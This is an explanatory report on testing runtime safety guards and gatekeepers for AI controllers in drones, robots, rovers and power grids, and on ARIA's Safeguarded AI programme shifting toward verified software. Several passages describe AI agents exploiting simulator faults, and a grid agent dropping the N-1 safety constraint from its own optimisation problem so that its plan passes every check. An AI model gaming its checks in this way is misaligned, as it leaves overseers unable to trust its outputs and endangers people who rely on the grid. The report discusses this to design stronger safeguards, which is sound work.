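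In the simulation, the main controller chose commands at random. The guard accepted about 70 per cent of them. The drone met the safety requirements in all 100,000 runs with the guard and never met them without it.

On the real drone, the main controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The guard accepted only 2.5 per cent of its east–west commands and 8 per cent of its north–south ones. Zhong and colleagues explain that the network performed worse on the real drone than in simulation because the model used to train it didn't match the actual machine. The drone left the permitted area when the network controlled it alone, but stayed inside with the guard.

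The two tests used different controllers, so the fall from 70 per cent to single figures doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. Zhong and colleagues give no success rate or number of flights for the real drone. The flight does show that the guard could run fast enough, taking about 4 milliseconds per decision, and that it could cope with a controller that had transferred badly. A motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied the drone's position, so the flight didn't test the guard with a poor state estimate.

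Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put more emphasis on computing faults. They ran a neural controller and a safety monitor on the same circuit board and used software to isolate them from each other. The monitor, a simple backup controller and the motor control were on the protected side. Three members of the team hold shares in the company that makes the isolation software.

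The first machine tested was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm must keep upright. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm. If the index reaches 1, the backup controller takes over, and the neural network gets control back only when the index is below 0.1. After somebody pushed the pole hard, it started to lose its balance under the network's control. The backup controller took over and steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

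The whole exchange between the two sides, including the network's calculation, had to finish within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measurements took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds under the limit. If the network misses its deadline, the monitor can switch to the backup controller.

The pendulum's monitor checks only the current state, so a single bad command could in theory carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. A stronger monitor would predict the next state before letting a command through. Nesti and colleagues left this out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That was reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it means relying on tests where the usual safety argument would have a proof.

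Their second machine was a four-wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The team had to set the distances at which the guard took each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

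The rover's network had learned in a simulated corridor and worked in the real one without further training. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyber-attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast, but the guard slowed it near the walls and the rover reached the end of the corridor. They recorded no missed obstacles or false stops, but they describe individual runs without giving a total, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the results.

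### Robot arms that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into a robot's movements. Researchers have begun to put safety filters around these models, and one recent trial counted failures on a real robot arm.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a barrier-function filter to the π0.5 model. A language model identifies an object the arm shouldn't touch, and depth images give its size and position. The filter surrounds the object and parts of the arm with imaginary ellipsoids and adjusts each command to keep them apart. It tracks the object in the camera image as the object moves.

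In simulation, the filter reduced the collision rate from 66 to 27 per cent, averaged over six kinds of hazard movement. The share of runs in which the robot completed its task without a collision rose from 29 to 50 per cent. When the object moved farthest, the filter slightly reduced the share of runs in which the robot completed its task, from 68 to 65 per cent.

Agarwal ran four tasks on the physical arm, a different and simpler machine. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. A difference that large would be unlikely if the filter had no effect. But with so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be from 4 to 46 per cent.

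The hardware rates, 69 and 19 per cent, are close to the simulated ones. This suggests that a simulator can predict roughly how much a filter will help, but the arms and tasks were different, so some of the agreement may be luck. Even 19 per cent would be far too high if the hazard were a person's hand.

Agarwal's design has several gaps that could let contacts through:

- The elbow and upper arm have no protection.
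- The filter updates the hazard's position about every quarter of a second, during which the simulated objects could move 12.5 mm.
- Tracking relies on the object staying at the same height and not turning much.
- If no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot carries out the model's original command.

The last gap is the most serious because the filter offers no protection when it can't find a safe command. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result, not a guarantee. A certified fallback would be an obvious improvement.

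*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. The system maps occupied space with depth cameras, then computes a function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in the free space between them. It uses this function as the margin in a barrier-function filter. In simulation, the robot with this system avoided collisions in 91.2 per cent of runs, compared with 23.1 per cent for π0.5 alone, and completed more tasks.

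The filter then ran in real time on a larger arm, in cluttered scenes with moving obstacles and people interfering. Its mathematical guarantee covers the arm and the object it holds, but only if the cameras never underestimate the space an obstacle occupies and the motors follow the commanded speeds closely enough.

### Why simulated success may not carry over

Realistic tests matter partly because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits faults in the simulator. For example, an agent may learn to push a peg into a tight hole in a way that works only because the simulated contact is too soft. A guard that uses the same simulator will approve the push, and the experiment will count it as a safe success.

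Running the agent's plans in a second simulator can expose some of these faults, because different programs tend to have different ones.

When a guard and its test simulator share a model, the test checks the guard against its own assumptions. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the random disturbances came from the same model that the guard used for its predictions. The guard's limit of 1 per cent allowed up to about 1,000 violations in 100,000 runs, but there were none. This suggests that the guard is very cautious when its model is right, but the simulation did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

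Testers can partly fix this by changing the simulator without telling the guard's designers. They might set the trolley's braking deceleration anywhere between 1 and 2 m/s², add a sensor delay, or make a person disappear from the sensor readings for half a second. This tests the guard against errors its designers didn't choose, but only those the testers have thought of.

Delays and sensor faults often surprise engineers. The wheel slip in the rover's corridor and the 24 millionths of a second left in the pendulum's cycle depend on the particular equipment, so engineers can add them to a simulator only after measuring them on that equipment.

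People are even harder to simulate, because they change their behaviour once they know what a machine does. Suppose the trolley's guard fails once in every 10,000 emergency stops. If staff step in front of the trolley once a day, it will hit somebody about every 27 years. If they come to expect it to stop and start doing this 20 times a day, it will hit somebody about every 16 months. The guard is as reliable as before, and no simulation with a fixed model of the staff would have predicted the change in their behaviour.

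### What simulators do better

Simulators are still the best place to study disasters. Nesti and colleagues could throw a cardboard box in front of their rover, but it would be wrong to put a real child at risk that way. In a simulator, researchers can have a child run out a thousand times, from different places and at different speeds, and rerun each case with a single change. If the only change is whether the guard is present, any difference in the outcome comes from the guard and not from luck.

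In a simulator, researchers can also tell which failures were avoidable, which they couldn't do on a real road. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a version that was given the car's true position. This separated the failures caused by poor information from those that even the better-informed guard couldn't prevent.

A simulated failure is usually more informative than a simulated success. If a guard fails with perfect measurements and unlimited time, it is unlikely to do better with a dirty camera and limited time. The exception is a failure caused by a fault in the simulator, such as when a simulated gripper drops a cube that a real one would hold. Engineers can check a few simulated failures on hardware much more easily than they can search for rare failures there.

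### A staged path to operation

These strengths and weaknesses suggest testing a guard in stages, with more of the real system at each one:

| Stage | What is real | What the stage can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the software | Failures in rare and dangerous situations | Errors that the guard and simulator share |
| Hardware in the loop | The guard's computer, and sometimes the machine | Missed deadlines, connection faults and real braking | Real sensor readings and people |
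| Passive operation | The sensors, the site and the people | Missed detections, needless refusals and prediction errors | The effects of the agent's own actions |
| Limited control | Everything, within tight limits | Late interventions and people's reactions | Very rare failures and conditions outside the limits |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the trolley's guard runs on its onboard computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and receives the motor commands. The simulator has to run in real time, so a slow check can make the trolley react too late. Nesti and colleagues plan a version in which the AI receives simulated sensor data while a real vehicle moves. A trolley on an empty floor could then brake for a simulated person, and engineers could measure how its real brakes and wheels perform without putting anyone at risk.

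During passive operation, the existing driver or controller stays in charge. The agent proposes actions and the guard accepts or refuses them, but the software only records the results. If the guard refuses 3,000 of 100,000 proposals in a month, reviewers can check the recordings to see how many refusals were needless. They may find that the guard mistakes hanging plastic sheets for people. Engineers can also have the world model predict the effects of the driver's actions on every trip and compare its predictions with the sensor data.

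These records cover only what the driver did. If the driver always slows down before the loading bay, they can't show what would have happened if the agent had approached it fast. Finding that out requires giving the agent some control.

The first limits should keep the harm from a mistake small. At 0.5 m/s, the trolley's braking distance is about 6 cm, and it has one-sixteenth of its kinetic energy at 2 m/s. The team could run it only at quiet times, with a supervisor who can stop it. A grid operator might let the agent adjust one battery by a few megawatts. The team should decide in advance what evidence would justify loosening the limits, for example that every measured stop was within the predicted range and no intervention came too late.

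When something goes wrong, the team should return to the stage that could have caught it. If a command came late, that means more hardware-in-the-loop testing. If the system failed to detect a person, it means more passive operation. A new agent should also start in passive operation, even if the guard hasn't changed, because the world model needs new tests.

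## Whether to demonstrate in physical sectors or in software first

Moving a gatekeeper through those stages in a warehouse or control room can take years. Software tests are quicker, and a failed one does less damage, so anyone funding a demonstration has to decide whether to start with a physical sector or with software. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to demonstrate gatekeepers in physical sectors such as energy and transport. By May 2026 it had cancelled the second phase of that work and put cybersecurity first.

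### The original case for physical sectors

Dalrymple invited proposals for applications in August 2024 to disprove the claim that AI with safety guarantees has no more economic value than ordinary AI. If that claim is true, nobody will pay for a gatekeeper, however good its proofs are. The best places to test it are sectors where operators don't yet trust AI with important decisions, because AI with a gatekeeper doesn't have to compete there with cheaper AI without one. Dalrymple hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using such a system in daily work, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

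Ammann writes that the programme also originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. A working grid controller could have helped persuade governments that they would still get much of the benefit of AI under such a rule.

Dalrymple started the work on applications early so that the people building the tools would learn what users need. Otherwise they might spend three years on a modelling language and then find that it can't express a rule grid operators consider essential.

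Dalrymple left out software, although he considered it highly suitable. Software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, because the specification already implies the world model. For example, proving that a program always returns a list in alphabetical order doesn't require a model of the weather or a set of brakes. But ARIA's mission is to change beliefs about what is possible or valuable, and Dalrymple thought AI researchers already believed that verified software was both possible and valuable.

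### What the selection criteria rule out

Dalrymple set seven criteria for an early demonstration, and four of them largely determine whether a gatekeeper could work.

The area had to be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulties are not unsolved scientific problems. Experts should broadly agree on how the process works and be able to measure it in enough detail. The problem can have a great many parts or, less ideally, need slow computation. A railway with thousands of trains passes this test, but a system that must judge whether a new protein is toxic probably fails it, as does the care robot that has to know whether a man wanted to leave the room.

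It also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting state don't make the prediction useless. This rules out next month's weather at a particular airport but allows a city's total electricity demand tomorrow evening, even though nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle.

Problems had to come in a range of sizes. A grid team can start with three lines and one power station, work up towards a national network, and find out at what size the proofs become too slow. A one-off decision, such as where to build a particular dam, does not come in a range of sizes.

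Finally, somebody had to be doing the job already, even if only roughly or at great expense, so that researchers could measure whether the new system did better. The existing method also tends to provide a fallback, since operators can return to it when the gatekeeper refuses a proposal.

The other three criteria were that unreliability currently keeps AI out of the area, that success would be worth billions of pounds, and that the team has unbiased data or a plan to deal with bias.

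Dalrymple's list of possible areas included weather prediction and robots in human environments, which would struggle to meet his own criteria. Strict criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they limit what a success would prove. A gatekeeper that could run a power grid would give little reason to expect that one could be built for a household robot.

### The first-phase pilots

ARIA budgeted £5.4 million for about ten pilots of 12 to 15 months. It funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The teams had to study what users need, write models and specifications by hand, and produce test problems for the rest of the programme. Two to four teams would then share about £8 million more. In June 2025, Dalrymple still planned to choose the areas for those teams by July 2026 and to have products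 or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027. Because the first phase was preparation, the lack of a working gatekeeper at the end of it does not mean it failed.

The pilot with the fullest public account is SAILS, in which the start-up HASH studied supply chains for medicines. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH found that much of the reasoning behind decisions existed only in experts' heads, including when they consider it acceptable to bend a rule. A gatekeeper can't check a rule that nobody has written down, so this is the kind of discovery Dalrymple hoped for when he started the pilots early.

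HASH models supply chains with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might be a batch of vaccine, a place might be a warehouse, and an event such as loading a lorry moves the token to the next place. In the extended version that HASH uses, a token can also carry quantities that change continuously and at random, such as the batch's temperature.

In a post on a programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, HASH's Dei Vilkinsons works through an example in which a delayed vaccine shipment is getting too warm. The model tracks the batch's location, temperature history and remaining shelf life, along with the weather, likely journey times and replacement stock. The controller can keep the shipment moving, hold it in cold storage, reroute it or send replacement stock. It must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment, choose a step that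 raises the risk of overheating, or move stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.

Suppose the batch must stay below 8°C, is now at 5°C, and is warming by 0.3 to 0.5°C an hour. The destination is four to seven hours away, so the batch could reach 8.5°C on the way, and the gatekeeper refuses to let the lorry continue. A cold store is two hours away, and the batch would be no warmer than 6°C on arrival, so the gatekeeper allows the detour. This problem is much easier than the trolley's, because the check can take minutes and the batch can wait safely in cold storage, at least until a hospital runs short.

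HASH has produced a library of supply-chain processes, mathematical models built with the University of Oxford and others, synthetic data, and Petrinaut, an open-source tool for working with Petri nets. HASH can use the synthetic data to test whether the software handles a delayed lorry correctly, but it needs evidence from its industrial partners to show that real containers warm as slowly as the modelled ones.

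The automated-driving pilot, SAFER-ADS, received £460,000. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes the team's plan to simulate real driving scenarios and write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that fits existing automotive standards. The team wants to study how to get from assuring a narrow component, such as an object classifier, to assuring a much broader AI system. The announcement came at the start of the project and contains no results or definition of an unsafe outcome. Because the work takes place in simulation, it can test the form of the safety argument but not whether the argument holds on a road.

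At Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to use probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification tool, to check AI systems that manage business processes. Other pilots covered energy systems (SAINTES, at University of Exeter), radio networks (the company Net AI), biopharmaceutical manufacturing (University of Birmingham) and ageing infrastructure (the companies Mind Foundry and WSP).

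### Dispatching a power grid

Grid dispatch, or deciding how much power each station and battery should supply, meets Dalrymple's criteria better than almost anything else on his list. The state includes the flow on each line, the output of each station, the charge in each battery and the position of each switch. The actions are to raise or lower output, charge or discharge batteries, open or close switches and, as a last resort, disconnect customers. Supply must match demand, voltages must stay within a band, and no line may carry more than its rating for long.

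The most important safety rule is called N-1. A grid with N components in service must be able to lose any one of them and keep working within its limits. Operators put this rule into the optimisation problem they solve to set the output of power stations, known as security-constrained economic dispatch:

minimise the total cost of generation

subject to supply = demand, every flow within its limit now, and every flow within its limit after the loss of any one component

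Suppose a town uses a steady 150 MW. It can import power over two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, for £40 per megawatt-hour, or run a local gas plant for £90. The cheapest plan is to import everything. Each line then carries 75 MW, within its rating, and the town pays £6,000 an hour. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 150 MW. To satisfy N-1, the town can import no more than 100 MW and must get the other 50 MW from the gas plant, which raises the cost to £8,500 an hour.

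An agent that learned only to cut costs would have an incentive to break this rule, because doing so would save £2,500 an hour and the agent would rarely encounter the consequences. If each line fails once a year on average, a three-month trial of the cheap plan has about a 61 per cent chance of passing without a failure. A gatekeeper doesn't have to wait for a failure, because it removes each component from its model in turn and recalculates the flows.

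A good agent can also cut costs under this rule. Suppose each line can carry 120 MW for 20 minutes before it overheats. The town could then import 120 MW and run the gas plant at 30 MW, as long as the plant can add 20 MW within 20 minutes of a line failure. This costs £7,500 an hour, £1,000 less than the more cautious plan. The gatekeeper has to check the recovery as well as the failure, much as black-box Simplex checks a stored plan. If the gas plant adds 1 MW a minute in the world model but only half that in reality, the surviving line will still be carrying 110 MW at the 20-minute limit.

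Checking that the grid can survive two losses at once takes far more calculation. At 10 milliseconds per calculation, checking the loss of each component in a 1,000-component grid takes 10 seconds in total, and checking the loss of every pair takes about 83 minutes. These calculations give only the flows after the grid has settled, so a slower, more detailed simulation has to show that it settles at all.

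Researchers mostly train and test grid agents in software. A common choice is Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, in which an agent can change how lines connect at substations and adjust power stations. Like MuJoCo, it gives the researcher its full state and waits for the next command. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents in energy systems, notes that the few prototype agents that run the whole dispatching process do so only on simulators.

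They also predict eight ways in which such agents could fail on a real grid, two of which bear on gatekeepers. In the first, a plan ends in a safe state but passes through an unsafe one. Suppose the town has a third identical line on standby and wants to use it in place of line A, which needs maintenance. If the agent connects the third line before it disconnects A, the town always has at least two lines connected. If it disconnects A first, line B carries all 100 MW of imports until the third line is connected, and a fault on B during that time would black out most of the town. Both sequences end in the same safe state, so a gatekeeper that checks only the final state would approve either.

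The second can occur when no plan satisfies all the rules. Suppose demand rises to 170 MW on a hot day and the gas plant can produce only 60 MW. With imports capped at 100 MW, the town is 10 MW short. Someone has to decide whether to disconnect customers or suspend N-1 for an hour. An AI agent that formulates its own optimisation problem might drop the N-1 constraint, and its answer would then pass every check against the new problem. Zhang and colleagues would therefore apply an external check to the problem the agent poses rather than the action it proposes. The gatekeeper needs its own copy of the specification, which the agent can't edit, and a list of who may relax each rule.

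Zhang and colleagues would keep agents away from protective equipment that acts within seconds, and consider agents useful for decisions that take minutes to days. They want operators to grant more autonomy only on evidence from rare conditions, not on accumulated hours of ordinary running. At the higher levels of autonomy, staff would practise taking over without the agent so that they keep the skill. These precautions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test any part of its proposed framework. Its claim that an agent is useful only if it takes on the whole dispatching process also seems too strong. An agent that only suggested a cheaper mix of imports and gas could save the town money, and a gatekeeper could check its suggestion without giving it control of the switches.

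ARIA's pilots also included a different kind of grid project, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. Many cooperating AI agents would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, because a central controller couldn't handle so many devices. The safety problem is that individually harmless decisions can together overload the grid. If a street's transformer can carry 500 kW and the houses are using 200 kW, 60 cars that start charging at 7 kW each when the price drops will overload it by 120 kW. The team set out to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform for comparing agents. The project ran from February 2025 to May 2026, and its page lists these aims but no results. The university says grid operators haven't adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees, which supports Dalrymple's view that a gatekeeper could have economic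 value.

### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA abandoned its original plan in stages. In November 2025 it announced that it had dropped a planned £18 million award to a new non-profit that would have trained AI systems to write world models and find proofs. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to its open-source tools for modelling and proof.

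ARIA later cancelled the second phase of physical applications. It let the existing pilots run to their planned end and considered extending a few of the best. Ammann took over as director, and in her thesis of May 2026 she made cybersecurity the first area of application. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that will try to prove properties of real software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding averages about £2.75 million per project, roughly five times the planned average for a physical pilot.

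ARIA has given several reasons for the change:

- AI was advancing so fast that the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and software gives quicker feedback than physical systems.
- AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and more common, so defenders needed help urgently.
- Companies had openly released AI with dangerous uses. The original plan had hoped they might not, and had meant to offer gatekeepers as a safer way to deploy it.
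- Timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so Ammann chose to strengthen society's defences instead.

ARIA did not report that gatekeepers fail in physical systems. It couldn't have based its decision on the pilots' final results, because some pilots were still running. Ending the second phase still means losing evidence, because that phase would have produced the first deployments. The decision leaves the question of whether gatekeepers work in physical systems as open as it was in 2024.

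The change also isn't permanent. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and industrial processes as later targets and is considering another call for applications in 2027. Vilkinsons writes that HASH is now leading work to apply the programme's tools in real production settings. Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* (2026), which appeared in the notebook that September, uses the same kind of Petri net to model an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory.

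### What verified software protected on a helicopter

The strongest precedent for starting with software is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led it. HACMS teams put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and then had skilled attackers try to break in. Ammann reports that the verified components held up under sustained attack.

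One of those components was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. If an attacker takes over the program that handles a camera, a correct microkernel stops that program from tampering with the flight controls. The proof covers every input the attacker might try.

The proof doesn't cover the helicopter as a physical machine. It needs no model of the rotor, the wind or the ground, and it would still hold if the flight software ran exactly as written and crashed the helicopter. A false position signal could also reach the software through a permitted channel and cause a navigation error without any tampering with the code. HACMS showed that verified software can withstand determined attackers on a real vehicle, but it did not test a world model of flight or a gatekeeper for an AI pilot.

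In its call for security projects, ARIA argues that software favours the defender once proofs become easy to produce. It uses "pure cyber" to mean attacks that work only by sending data to code running on hardware. The possible behaviours of that code are bounded, and people can in principle describe them completely, whereas nobody can list everything that might roll across a warehouse floor. If a proof shows that the code never departs from its specification, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

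Until recently, the labour required for proofs made this impractical for most software. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. AI could change this by searching for the proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it didn't test whether AI can work out what a program should do.

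Even in software, a proof can rest on a wrong model. A compiler may introduce an error that wasn't in the verified source code, and manufacturers often describe how a processor behaves only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. ARIA leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and information that leaks through physical effects. The remaining "pure cyber" category accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, by the estimate ARIA uses. Because a specification may omit a real route of attack, ARIA is also hiring a team of attackers to test whatever the other teams prove.

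### Weighing the two orders

Software's biggest advantage is speed. ARIA's security teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for the attackers, and one week to review the results and choose a new target. A project that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 has time for about eight cycles. A physical pilot took more than a year before a gatekeeper could be tried. If AI progresses as fast as ARIA expects, tools that improve every two months are more likely to keep up.

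Physical gatekeepers would benefit from this work too. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall for the connections from power stations and water systems to their control rooms. Such a firewall would make it much harder for an outsider to falsify the three substation readings that a grid guard relies on. A runtime guard is also software, so proving that its code does what its designers intended would remove one source of failure.

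But success in software wouldn't answer the hardest physical questions, such as how much the trolley's braking varies, whether a camera detects a person behind a pallet, or whether a network model includes last month's solar panels. It would also change few minds. Dalrymple's 2024 objection was that AI researchers already believed in verified software, and eight successful security projects would mostly show that it can be built more cheaply and at a larger scale than before. That would be valuable for security, but it wouldn't answer Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds, who never doubted that proofs work on code.

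The economic argument for physical sectors also has a limit, because a team could build a sound gatekeeper and still find no buyer. LF Energy, which supports open-source software for the energy industry, lists several reasons that AI research rarely reaches grid control rooms. Operators can't see why a system recommends something, researchers seldom design their software to fit operators' existing platforms, and few studies deal with operators' trust or working habits. A certificate would give operators a reason to trust a recommendation, but it wouldn't connect the software to the control room or make its advice easier to understand. These obstacles are a good reason to involve users early.

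Other groups are still working on AI for physical sectors, though not always with gatekeepers. LF Energy's *AI4REALNET LFE TAC* (2026) describes a European project on AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic, in which people remain accountable for decisions. The University of Oxford's *Martin Doff-Sotta* page describes a project to develop provably safe algorithms for grids by combining AI forecasts with control theory. These projects may produce useful models and data, but building an assistant that advises a human doesn't test whether a gatekeeper can safely refuse or replace an AI system's commands.

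ARIA's reasons justify spending most of the money on software first. They are a weaker argument for stopping the physical demonstrations, because some physical evidence can't be hurried. A grid has one winter peak a year, so a gatekeeper that starts monitoring a control room in 2028 can't have operated through two winters before 2030, however good the proof tools are by then. A team could start passive operation before those tools are finished, by running a simple N-1 guard alongside the existing dispatchers, recording what it would have refused, and measuring how often its model of the grid was wrong. Under ARIA's original budget, each second-phase team would have received £2 million to £4 million, so one such grid pilot would have cost about as much as one of the eight security projects.
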